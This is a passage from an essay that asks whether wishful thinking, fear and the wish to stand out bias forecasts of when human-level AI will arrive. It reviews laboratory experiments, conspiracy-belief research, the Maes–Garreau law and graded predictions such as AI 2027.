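Here w reflects how much a person values pleasant anticipation, and the variance measures how uncertain she is. In Mayraz's own theory, people don't weigh costs at all. Wishes simply leak into their beliefs:

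shift = k × stake × variance

where k is how optimistic the person is by nature. According to the first formula, a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. In fact the gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus, £569 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. The increase may be chance, but the data clearly don't fit a fall to a fifth. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a forecaster may be biased even when an error would cost her a lot.

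Both formulas predict that uncertainty increases the bias, and the results fit that prediction, with a gap of £635 on the charts that students found harder to predict and £269 on the easier ones. If the formulas held for AGI, the effect could be large, because the bias is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Someone whose uncertainty about the date has a standard deviation of 20 years would shift 16 times as far as someone with the same wish and a standard deviation of 5 years. We can't tell from Mayraz's charts whether the pattern extends that far.

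*Farmers and Bakers*, a later replication by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, found the opposite tendency, towards pessimism. So the experiment that looks most like technological forecasting has produced one clear result that is evidence of wishful thinking and one that is evidence against it.

### Electric shocks and losses

Mayraz's students could only gain more or gain less, whereas a person who dreads AGI fears being harmed. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to that fear in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, which reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Before each block of trials, they learned which direction was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of getting an electric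 shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and they could win up to €20 for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

Someone who wants to feel safe will tend to see the harmless pattern, so she will make more mistakes when the pattern is dangerous. If she is right about 75% of harmless patterns and 65% of dangerous ones, the experimenters would give her a wishful thinking score of 10, the difference between the two. They kept switching which direction was dangerous, so a general habit of seeing left tilts could not produce this result.

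In the shock experiment, people were less accurate about patterns that signaled a possible shock. The same happened in three online experiments where the threat was losing money. The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out, as Mayraz had found for charts. It persisted late in the experiments, and some people were consistently more prone to it than others.

Larger rewards for accuracy reduced the bias only when people could gather better evidence. In the first three experiments, raising the reward as much as 200-fold made people slower and, by their own account, more focused, but no less biased. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether an array of 100 dots was mostly red or mostly blue, and could count the dots. Higher rewards in this experiment reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate.

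This suggests that incentives should help more with some AI forecasts than with others. A forecaster with money at stake on next year's score on a coding test can look up past scores, run the current models and ask what the companies plan to release. If the money is on the year of AGI instead, most of her uncertainty will remain despite extra effort.

The fifth experiment compared losses directly with gains. People again showed wishful thinking when they stood to lose money. When the same task offered gains, they showed none and were if anything pessimistic, as in the failed replication of Mayraz. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory results were so mixed because nearly all the experiments used gains.

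If that is right, the charge that people who give late dates can't face what is coming is the better supported of the two, since it fits the experiments with shocks and losses. The charge against early dates depends on evidence that hope makes people expect good things, and that evidence is less consistent. This comparison has limits, because people also dread ageing and death, so someone who wants AI to save her life may be motivated by fear as much as by hope.

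Researchers have also tried to show that emotion makes bad outcomes seem more likely. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that having a stake in an event agitates people, and that they mistake the agitation for a sign that the event is likely, whether it is good or bad. If so, dread might make people expect AGI sooner. But de Molière and Harris (2016) couldn't reproduce the results, and their combined analysis supported there being no such effect.

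### Good news and bad news

Other experiments test how people change their minds. Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of various misfortunes, told them how often each one happens to people like them, and asked again. People adjusted their estimates more after unexpectedly good news than after unexpectedly bad news, which is the asymmetry that Bénabou and Tirole expect.

Shah and colleagues replied that people who follow the rules of probability perfectly could produce the same pattern. For example, a non-smoker might think that 30% of people get a certain disease and put her own risk at 20% because she doesn't smoke. If she then hears that the average is 30%, a researcher might count this as bad news because 30% is more than 20%. But she already believed that was the average, so she is right not to change her estimate. If the sample contains many people like her,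 the group will appear to ignore bad news.

Engelmann and colleagues note that these studies also didn't vary what people wanted. Barron tested beliefs about the chance of winning money, where people had no private knowledge of this kind, and found no difference between responses to good and bad news.

The dispute matters for anyone who hopes to detect bias in AI forecasters by watching how they update their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI by 2032 doesn't move her date when a new model disappoints everyone else. She may be ignoring bad news, or she may have expected a weak model and already allowed for it. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what she expected before the model came out.

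### Whether skill protects people

Most of the people in these experiments were students, sports fans or online volunteers. Many AI forecasters are better with numbers than they are. The best-known evidence that this skill doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2017. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a made-up trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better. Of the 128 who didn't, 107 got better. More patients improved with the cream than without it, but the rate of improvement was lower with it, at 75% compared with 84%. As one would expect, people who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

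Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. Numerate people then found the right answer much more often when it suited their politics, so the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan proposed that people stop at the obvious answer if they like it, but if they don't, those with the skill do the harder calculation.

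Later work has cast doubt on this. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. Kahan's design is also open to the objection about prior beliefs. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans work should check the table more carefully if it seems to show otherwise, and a numerate person is better able to check.

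Numerical skill seems to give little protection against this kind of bias, and it is unclear whether it makes the bias worse. More confident people may be more biased. In Mayraz's data, the gap between roles was £628 among the more confident half of his students and £276 among the rest, although this difference could be due to chance.

### Recent work and the missing experiment on AI

Some psychologists now question whether wishful thinking has to be irrational. *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible* (2024) argues that setting a goal gives people feelings they can reasonably treat as evidence. Two groups with the same prior beliefs but opposite goals could then reach opposite conclusions without breaking the rules of probability. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) reanalysed the 2024 paper's first three experiments with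 the excluded participants included, and the findings held. They could only partly reproduce the fifth, and the data for the fourth were not available. If the theory is right, experiments that randomly assign goals can show that the goals changed people's beliefs, but not that those people reasoned badly.

Apparently nobody has randomly assigned people a stake in an AI forecast. The nearest thing is Meikle and Bonner's work on people who resist the implications of rapid progress, but they didn't control what people wanted. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. A researcher could promise half of a group of AI engineers $500 if the best score on some test passes 80% by December, promise the other half $500 if it doesn't, and pay everyone for accuracy. Any difference between the two groups' forecasts would be at least partly due to the stake. A third group that heard a lot about high scores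 but had no stake in them would help rule out the effect of attention.

### How much carries over to timelines

Forecasting AGI involves extreme forms of the conditions that increased bias in the laboratory. The evidence is ambiguous, and people may believe that their savings, careers or lives depend on the answer. If a small wager can bias how a student reads a price chart, then what people want probably biases how some of them read AI progress.

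The size of the bias is much harder to estimate. In the experiments, people waited seconds for a shock or days for a football result. AGI may be decades away, and it isn't clear how such a long wait would affect the emotions involved. A distant threat may frighten people less, which would give them less reason to deny it. But someone who worries about AI every day for years has far more to gain from a comforting belief than someone who waits eight seconds for a shock.

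Expertise also makes the comparison uncertain. Krizan and Windschitl cite evidence that even professional investment managers tend to expect what they prefer, but this is a correlation, and the managers may prefer certain outcomes because they expect them. Experts can find more evidence than students, which should reduce the bias where the evidence settles the question, but they can also think of more ways to explain away unwelcome evidence.

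Another important difference is that the experimenters chose events people couldn't influence. They did so because a wish can be a good reason to raise a forecast if the person can act on it. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so is more likely to win. If AI company leaders want AGI by 2030 and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, their wish makes an early date more likely, and outsiders who know about the spending should take it into account too. The wish distorts the leaders' forecast only if they expect more from the effort than the evidence supports.

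However, the spending can mislead outsiders. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, ran two experiments with laboratory markets and found that people bet more heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took those bets as a sign of favourable information and became more optimistic themselves. An investor who backs an AI company mainly out of hope could likewise make people more optimistic if they assume he knows something.

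Experiments that assign people a stake in an outcome have mostly produced modest biases, such as 3 to 10 percentage points in the darts contests. A 10-point shift could turn a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 into 40%, which would matter to a government or an investor. It would explain only a small part of the disagreement between someone who says 90% and someone who says 10%. Stronger wishes and greater uncertainty might produce larger shifts, but no experiment has tested that for a forecast that runs decades ahead.

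## Experiments on the appeal of knowing what others do not

In the experiments on wishful thinking, people wanted an event to happen or not to happen. But a belief can also be attractive because few other people hold it. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may dread it and still enjoy having seen something her family and colleagues have missed. The pleasure starts when she adopts the belief and lasts as long as most people disagree with her, whether or not AGI ever comes. The closest experimental evidence on this motive comes from research on conspiracy theories.

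### Need for uniqueness

Need for uniqueness is the desire to be reasonably different from other people. Psychologists treat it as partly a stable trait and partly a passing state, since people who have just learned that they are much like everyone else may feel a stronger desire to stand out. People with a high need for uniqueness tend to prefer scarce products and rare experiences. In 1986, the psychologist Abelson compared beliefs to possessions. In his view, an unusual opinion can set a person apart much as an unusual possession can.

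Researchers usually measure the trait with a short questionnaire. People rate themselves from 1 to 5 on four items such as "I prefer being different from other people", and the average is their score. An older questionnaire has 32 items on how little people care about others' reactions, how much they dislike always following rules, and how willing they are to defend their beliefs in public. Critics object that it focuses on public and risky ways of being different. Neither questionnaire is about knowledge, so someone with no interest in secrets could get a high score because she likes to dress oddly.

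### Conspiracy theories as scarce information

People who believe in a conspiracy theory can feel better informed than most because they think they know a secret. In *I Know Things They Don’t Know!*, Lantian, Muller and colleagues (2017) tested in four studies whether this feeling is part of the appeal of conspiracy theories. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first study, 190 French adults rated how true they thought ten conspiracy theories were, including one about the murder of President Kennedy. They then rated how far the information behind their answers was hidden from public view. The correlation between the two ratings was .46, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both ratings follow bell curves, a person in the top half for conspiracy belief has about a 65% chance of also being in the top half for feeling that they hold hidden information.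 Lantian and colleagues found no sign that people who firmly rejected the theories felt special too.

Anyone who believes that officials covered up the truth about Kennedy more or less has to think that the truth is hidden, so the correlation doesn't show that people enjoy having hidden information, or that they believe the theory because of it.

The second study measured the need for uniqueness directly. Among 208 Americans recruited online, it correlated with conspiracy belief at .17 (p = .015, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 1.5% of the time if there were no real link). A one-question measure of conspiracy belief gave nearly the same result, .18. In an exploratory analysis of the three parts of the older questionnaire, only the dislike of always following rules was clearly linked to conspiracy belief, at .22. So people who believe these theories may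 be more defiant than eager to be unique.

The other two studies were experiments. In the first, French psychology students wrote about the importance of either individuality or conformity, then read an invented newspaper article about a bus crash in Moldova that had killed 45 people, eight of them opposition politicians. Few of the students knew anything about Moldova, and none could have had an opinion about the crash beforehand, so the experiment avoided the problem of prior beliefs that affects much research on political reasoning. On a nine-point scale, belief that the crash was a plot averaged 4.97 among students who had written about individuality and 4.52 among those who had written about conformity (p = .078, just short of the conventional .05 threshold for significance).

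That comparison covers 143 students. It excludes 12 others because two judges thought they had not followed the writing instructions. Lantian and colleagues don't list this among the exclusions they planned for that experiment. With the 12 included, the p-value rises to .21, and it is no longer clear that the writing task affected the students' need for uniqueness.

The last experiment borrowed Kunda's method of persuading people that a trait is desirable. 375 French speakers read about invented research showing either that people who try to be different do better in life or that people who try to be similar to others do. They listed three possible reasons for the finding and then read the article about the crash. Belief in a plot averaged 5.32 in the group told that being different helps and 4.97 in the other group (p = .081). But the two groups rated their own need for uniqueness almost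 identically, at 4.80 and 4.76. The researchers suggest that people felt awkward about claiming a trait they had just read was an advantage. That may be right, but without evidence that the need for uniqueness changed, it is hard to attribute the difference in belief to it.

The researchers had planned from the start to combine the two experiments, which together showed a difference of 0.21 standard deviations (p = .016). With a difference of that size, a random person from the groups encouraged to be different would believe in the plot more than a random person from the other groups about 56% of the time. If that is the true size of the effect, an experiment with 143 people would reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance only about one time in four, and one with 375 people about half the time. The two near misses are therefore weak evidence against the idea, and the excluded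 students and the failed check make them weak evidence for it too. Neither experiment had a neutral group, so praise of conformity may have lowered belief in the plot without praise of individuality having raised it.

### An invented theory about smoke detectors

Imhoff and Lamberty (2017) tested the same idea at about the same time in *Too special to be duped*. Their first two studies, which were mainly surveys, are described in *Believing widely doubted conspiracy theories satisfies some people’s need to feel special* (Oxenham, 2017). The first asked 238 Americans about 99 conspiracy theories, and the second asked another 465 about a selection that included famous and obscure ones. In both, people with a higher need for uniqueness believed more of the theories.

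Imhoff and Lamberty call the association between need for uniqueness and conspiracy belief "modest but robust". Lantian and colleagues combined the correlations from all three of Imhoff and Lamberty's studies with two of their own and got an average of .20, which means that need for uniqueness accounts for about 4% of the variation in conspiracy belief.

The third study is the most relevant to AI timelines because it varied how rare a belief appeared to be. The researchers made up a theory that smoke detectors produce dangerous "hypersound" and presented it to 290 people. They told half of them that 81% of Germans believed the theory, and the other half that 81% doubted it. Overall, the two groups did not differ in how much they believed it, which suggests that rarity does not make beliefs more attractive to people in general. Presenting the theory as a minority view increased belief only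 among people with a strong conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to see secret plots behind events.

Imhoff and Lamberty take this as support for the idea that people adopt conspiracy beliefs to feel unique, but there is another explanation. A person with a strong conspiracy mentality already thinks that most people fail to notice the plots around them. If she hears that 81% of Germans believe in this one, she has some reason to doubt it, because she would expect a real plot to be better hidden. She could therefore favour the minority view without caring whether it made her special. The experiment would have separated these explanations better if the effect of rarity had depended directly on need for uniqueness.

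After the researchers explained that they had invented the theory, a quarter of the participants still believed it to some degree. Oxenham reports that this persistent belief was more common among people with a high need for uniqueness.

### Whether the findings held up

A later analysis, *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024), pooled 279 studies of the motives behind conspiracy beliefs. *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism*, published by the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), summarizes another such analysis by Bettina Rottweiler and Paul Gill. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that someone in the top half for need for uniqueness is also in the top half for conspiracy belief, where 50% would mean no link.

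| Analysis | Correlation | 95% interval | Chance of being in the top half for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lantian and colleagues, five samples | .20 | .13 to .26 | 56% |
| Biddlestone and colleagues, before correction | .18 | .06 to .29 | 56% |
| Biddlestone and colleagues, corrected for missing studies | .01 | −.15 to .17 | 50% |
| CREST | .11 | .06 to .17 | 54% |

The correction matters because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Biddlestone and colleagues noticed a lack of published results near zero, and when they adjusted for it, the link almost vanished. They doubt that the true link is zero, because other research has found that people who publicly endorse conspiracy theories seem more unique to others. This is a weak argument, since people can seem unusual without wanting to. A better reason to doubt that the link is zero is that the correction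 is imprecise. Its interval extends to .17, close to the original estimate, and the method can mislead when studies are few or their results vary widely.

Other traits predict conspiracy belief much better than need for uniqueness does. In the CREST analysis, need for uniqueness had the smallest correlation of the 15 statistically significant psychological risk factors, while perceived discrimination had a correlation of .54 and perceived threat .40. *The conspiratorial mind* (2023), a review of 170 studies by Bowes and colleagues, found the strongest links with sensing danger, with relying on intuition and having odd beliefs, and with being antagonistic and acting superior. Acting superior may overlap with the pleasure of knowing more than other people. Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that narcissism explains part of the link between need for uniqueness and conspiracy belief.

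The experimental effect has replicated less well than the correlation. Altgilbers (2025) found the usual correlation in the first study of a University of Arkansas dissertation, *Clarifying the Role of Need for Uniqueness in Preferences for Conspiratorial Beliefs*, and then ran two experiments. In one, some people were told that they were highly unique and others that they were very similar to everyone else. In the other, people were told that they were either highly or moderately unique. Neither kind of feedback changed conspiracy beliefs by itself. Both had effects that depended on how people prefer to think, such as how much they trust their intuition. Such effects need independent replication, because a researcher can divide people in many ways and some division will often show a difference by chance.

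Biddlestone and colleagues found the same contrast for social motives in general, a category that includes need for uniqueness and narcissism. The correlational studies showed a significant link with conspiracy beliefs, but the experiments didn't. So people who like to be different are probably a little more inclined to believe conspiracy theories, but nobody has reliably shown that making people want to be different makes them more likely to believe these theories. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who has spent years defending an unpopular theory may come to take pride in being different.

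### From conspiracy theories to AI dates

None of these researchers asked about AI. Their participants, mostly students and online volunteers, judged theories about secret plots. An early AI timeline needn't involve a plot, though some critics compare belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. But people who believe in either an early timeline or a conspiracy theory can feel that they have understood something important before everyone else.

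Even if the findings carried over in full, the effect on dates would be small. Suppose people's median dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 15 years. With a correlation of .20, someone whose need for uniqueness is one standard deviation above average would give a date about 3 years earlier than average. With a correlation of .11, it would be less than 2 years earlier. Need for uniqueness could explain little of the disagreement between someone who says 2030 and someone who says 2060.

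The feeling of having scarce information is also harder to interpret for AI forecasts, because some people really do have such information. An engineer who has spent a month working with an unreleased model could truthfully say that the information behind her forecast is hidden from the public. If she scored high on the questionnaire from the first French study and also gave an early date, the most likely explanation would be what she has seen at work.

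### The rare view depends on the circle

People who need to feel different are drawn to whatever view is rare among those they compare themselves with, whether it puts AGI early or late. Someone can stand out by expecting AGI within five years if she lives in a town where hardly anyone has thought about it, but in an office where everyone expects that, she can stand out by saying it's forty years away.

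A small change to the earlier formula for motivated belief makes this concrete. As before, q is the probability that the evidence supports and p the one a person settles on, here for AGI by 2035. Let s be the share of her circle who expect AGI by then, and let k be how strongly she wants to differ from them, relative to how much errors cost her:

p = q + k(½ − s)

Suppose that q is 30% and k is 0.20. In a circle where only 10% expect AGI by 2035, she will put the probability at 38%. If she moves to a circle where 90% expect it, her estimate will fall to 22%, though the evidence and her character have not changed. In an evenly split circle, her wish to be different has no effect.

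These figures are invented, but the formula implies that the motive makes the two circles more alike, because it pushes people away from the majority in each. The motive therefore can't explain why people in one circle agree on early dates. If everyone at an AI company wanted above all to differ from their colleagues, many of them would doubt early dates.

The motive can explain agreement on early dates only if people compare themselves with outsiders. Lantian and colleagues mention a respectable theory that suggests they might. Under this theory, people want to belong as well as to be different, and being in a small, unusual group satisfies both wishes. Someone who expects AGI by 2028, and whose friends all expect it too, fits in with her friends and stands out from most other people. A department of academics who think AGI is hype that has fooled the public would satisfy both wishes by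 predicting late dates.

Both versions of the argument are plausible, so a critic can explain any forecast date by choosing the comparison group after hearing the date. Even fixing the group in advance may not determine whether the bias favors earlier or later dates, because in a circle where everyone says 2030, both 2027 and 2060 are unusual answers.

A taste for rare opinions, like any other motive, doesn't make a forecast wrong. Someone who predicted faster progress than most of the forecasters Todd scored, just to be different, would probably have been more accurate than they were.

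### A study that would test the idea

A direct test would have to measure need for uniqueness, vary how common early dates seem, and include social circles where different views are common. For example, a researcher could recruit several thousand members of the public and as many people who work on AI as possible. In a first session, she would measure their need for uniqueness, conspiracy mentality, narcissism and knowledge of AI. She would also ask how common they think early dates are among their friends and in their country, and whose opinions they compare their own with. This would establish each person's comparison group before anyone gave a date.

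Two weeks later, everyone would read the same definition of AGI and the same summary of the evidence. Each person would see the probabilities that ten earlier participants from her group had given for AGI by 2035, and would then give her own estimate. A computer would pick the ten at random, so some people would see mostly high answers and others mostly low ones. The researchers would not need to lie to participants the way Imhoff and Lamberty did about the Germans.

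Most people would probably move towards the answers they saw, often sensibly. If rarity attracts people, those with a high need for uniqueness should move less than others, or even move away, both among the public and among people who work on AI. But if early dates appeal to them as secret knowledge whatever their circle thinks, then in both groups they should give higher probabilities than others do, whichever answers they saw. If neither pattern appeared, the motive would have little to do with AI timelines.

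The researcher couldn't randomly assign people a need for uniqueness, and attempts to raise or lower it have not worked reliably so far. People with a high need might therefore resist the majority for some other reason, such as knowing more about AI, so the first session should measure knowledge too. She should also include a question that will be answered within a year, such as the best score on a particular test, and pay people for accuracy. She could then see whether people who moved away from the majority made less accurate forecasts than those who followed it.

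The study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about 700 people, nearly twice as many as Lantian and colleagues had in their larger experiment. Detecting an effect that depends on a second trait usually takes several times that number. Researchers could easily recruit that many people from the public, but not from a close circle of AI forecasters, where the study would probably detect only a strong effect.

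## Dated predictions since 1950

Since 1950, scientists, journalists and company founders have published dates for human-level AI, often when their careers or even their hopes of escaping death depended on it. People studied in experiments have seldom had anything at stake in AI, but experimenters can control what they want. Nobody controlled what the forecasters wanted or knew, so anyone searching their predictions for motives has to look for the patterns a motive would leave.

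Until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date can fail only by being too early. A list of failed dates will therefore make enthusiasts look less reliable than sceptics, even if both are equally bad at forecasting.

### Dates that arrive just in time

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and live forever. They expected the first superhuman AI to work out how, so they only had to stay alive until then. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such copying, and plotted their predicted dates against the year each would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who described the talk in a book, the years matched for everyone.

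Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she plotted or how close the matches were. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, generalised her observation in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He claimed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. He named this the Maes–Garreau law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

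Kelly gathered a new set of predictions about the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI is supposed to make the future unimaginable. Half of the predictors expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they would live to 100. This does not show that most predictors expected to live to see it, especially since few people reach 100.

Even if a large majority of predicted dates fell within the predictors' lifetimes, that wouldn't prove the predictors were hoping to be saved. A 35-year-old can expect to live about 45 more years. If people of all ages tend to give dates 20 or 30 years away, for whatever reason, most dates from 35-year-olds will fall within their lifetimes. Kelly suggested that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can picture before it, which would explain the pattern without a wish to be saved.

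Single cases can't show whether forecasters tend to expect AI within their own lifetimes, because some fit that pattern and others don't. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029, when he will be 81. Alan Turing, who proposed that test in 1950, expected machines to do fairly well at it by 2000, when he would have been 88.

### Testing the law

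Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the 95. If Maes was right, the predicted date should be close to the predictor's expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of it.

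That could still be more than chance would produce. An informal reanalysis on a web forum lists 37 of the gaps between predicted date and expected death, using one prediction per person and assuming a life expectancy of 80. Six of the dates fall within five years of the predictor's expected death, seven fall 6 to 16 years before it, and four fall 6 to 16 years after it. So the dates don't cluster around the end of life.

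These results test Maes's report that the predicted dates match the end of the predictor's life. Kelly's law is weaker, since it requires only that the dates come before then. The same reanalysis also tested Kelly's law and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it. When each person was counted only once, the figures were 19 and 27.

On these numbers, Kelly's "most" is wrong too, but the sample is biased towards late dates. It includes people of unknown age only if their predicted date was so late that they would obviously be dead by then. The law is also about favourable predictions, while the database includes people who feared AI or had no strong feelings about it. The evidence doesn't support the weaker law, but it isn't good enough to refute it.

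AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests whether people expect AI at the end of their lives by correlating their age with their predicted wait. If they do, a 30-year-old should predict AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10, producing a strong negative correlation. In a later version of the same database, the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Testing for a correlation between age and predicted wait would miss a law that only some people followed. Suppose that a third of predictors said AI would arrive at the end of their lives and the rest ignored their age. If ages had a standard deviation of 12 years and predicted waits one of 35, the correlation would be only about −0.11. Chance alone typically moves a correlation by 0.13 in a sample of about 60 people, so the effect would be hard to detect. Armstrong and Sotala's count, however, would have shown the pattern. If a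 third of their 55 predictors had followed the law, about 18 dates would have fallen near the predictor's death, but only 12 did, including any that fell there by chance.

So there is decent evidence that few people in the database predicted AI would arrive just in time to save them. Maes may still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts points out that the hope of survival should most affect predictions of something that would directly save the predictor, such as copying minds into computers. Human-level AI wouldn't do that by itself. A wish to be rescued could also make someone's predicted date ten years earlier without putting it near the end of her life, and none of these tests would detect that.

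### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found some truth in the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They found that 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed it 16 to 25 years in the future.

One explanation is that such a date is safe for a career. It is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove her wrong while she is still working. If so, motive would explain the cluster, although people might be choosing their public predictions strategically rather than holding biased beliefs.

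Two facts count against the career explanation. Journalists and amateurs have no career in AI to protect, but they chose the same range at least as often as the experts. The explanation also implies that older predictors should give shorter waits, because a researcher of 60 will probably have retired in ten years. The correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero, though the sample is again too small to rule out a modest effect.

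A cluster at twenty years could also arise without motivated reasoning. People like round numbers, and someone with only a vague sense that AI is neither imminent nor remote may choose twenty years to express it. The method of analysis may also have contributed. Armstrong reduced every prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range, so he recorded "10 to 30 years" as 20. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement about whether they described a range or a deadline.

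Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled by another resemblance, between the predictions that had already failed and the rest. Fifteen predictions gave dates that had passed without human-level AI, and the time between making a prediction and the date predicted was distributed much the same in those 15 as in the others. They thought recent predictors were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

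That conclusion is too strong. The 15 failures come from the same database, so they are partly being compared with themselves. The same predicted wait can also be wrong in one decade and right in another. "Twenty years" was badly wrong in 1965, but "16 to 25 years" in 2012 meant 2028 to 2037, which no longer looks silly. The cluster does suggest that many predictors were not working from evidence specific to their own time, because if they had been, the predicted wait should have shrunk as the evidence grew. It gives little reason to think that they wanted AI in twenty years.

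### Recent misses in both directions

More recent predictions often have a clearer definition and a nearer date, and sometimes the predictor has an obvious stake. *2025 in AI predictions* collects a number of them, including a 2024 prediction by Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. It rates the prediction "mostly false". Musk may have believed it, or he may have been talking to investors, and the prediction's failure doesn't help us tell which.

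Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100k that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not. By AGI, he meant a program that could prove theorems in a certain kind of software as well as he could. People don't usually offer bets of that size on things they don't believe, so he probably wasn't making the prediction for strategic reasons. Hope may have biased his estimate. But Armstrong and Sotala mention that people are often good at estimating how long a project will take unless it is their own, which can happen because they plan for the steps they know about and forget the ones that will go wrong.

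Forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when it would become affordable to train AI as capable as a human, using comparisons with the computing power of the brain. An analysis by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra was close on company spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between multiplying efficiency by about 4 and by about 240.

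Alexander traces the error mainly to a single paper that measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Cotra also rounded the figure down where someone else might have rounded it up, and she said she was least sure of this part. A wish to seem respectable could have influenced the rounding. But she worked for a funder that was worried about AI, so a wish to do important work would have pushed her the other way.

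Anthropic, which has an obvious financial interest in early dates, has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* expects that forecast to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It also expects AI to speed up research engineering at the leading companies about twofold by early 2027. In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had already sped up coding about twofold. Coding is only part of research engineering, but Redwood's forecast of the speed-up may have been a little too slow.

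### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known recent prediction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate all coding by early 2027 and become vastly more capable than humans by the end of that year. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had some standing as a forecaster because of a similar scenario he wrote in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that nearly all of the 2021 scenario came true, but he helped write the new one and so had a stake in Kokotajlo's reputation. Two of the exceptions were events that Kokotajlo expected too late, although critics accuse him of wanting everything to happen soon. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late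 2022.

*AI 2027* included many numbers so that its predictions could be checked later. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared them with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
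| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The misses were mostly too early, as one would expect if the authors were biased towards early dates or had described faster progress than they thought likely. Eli Lifland, another author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later by a year.

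People who grade their own predictions have many small chances to be lenient, but the authors passed up an obvious one. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, they averaged over categories, which gave a lower figure than either the mean (75%) or the median (84%) of the individual predictions.

When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in mid-2026, the result was 70–90%. Some of the rise came from faster progress, but the project had also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the bug-fixing test had been one of the clearest misses. It also dropped some predictions about computing power that had been mostly on pace, so not every change was in its favour. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. Its chosen survey showed no change, and the project wondered whether another measure would have been better,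 since more people did seem to be thinking about AI. That may well be true, but people also tend to say this when a measure shows they were wrong.

Even progress at 65% of the scenario's speed is much closer to the scenario's timeline than to one in which AI takes decades. The scenario allowed 1.75 years from publication to full automation of coding. At 75% of that speed it would take 2.3 years, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take until early 2028. For coding to become fully automated only in 2045, progress would have to run at about 9% of the scenario's speed. This assumes that the later steps are no harder to predict than the early ones, which many sceptics would dispute. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes, someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing can expect rapid gains on them and still expect AGI late.

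### Problems in the model

The scenario came with a statistical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. A computational physicist reviewed the model's code soon after publication and found serious faults.

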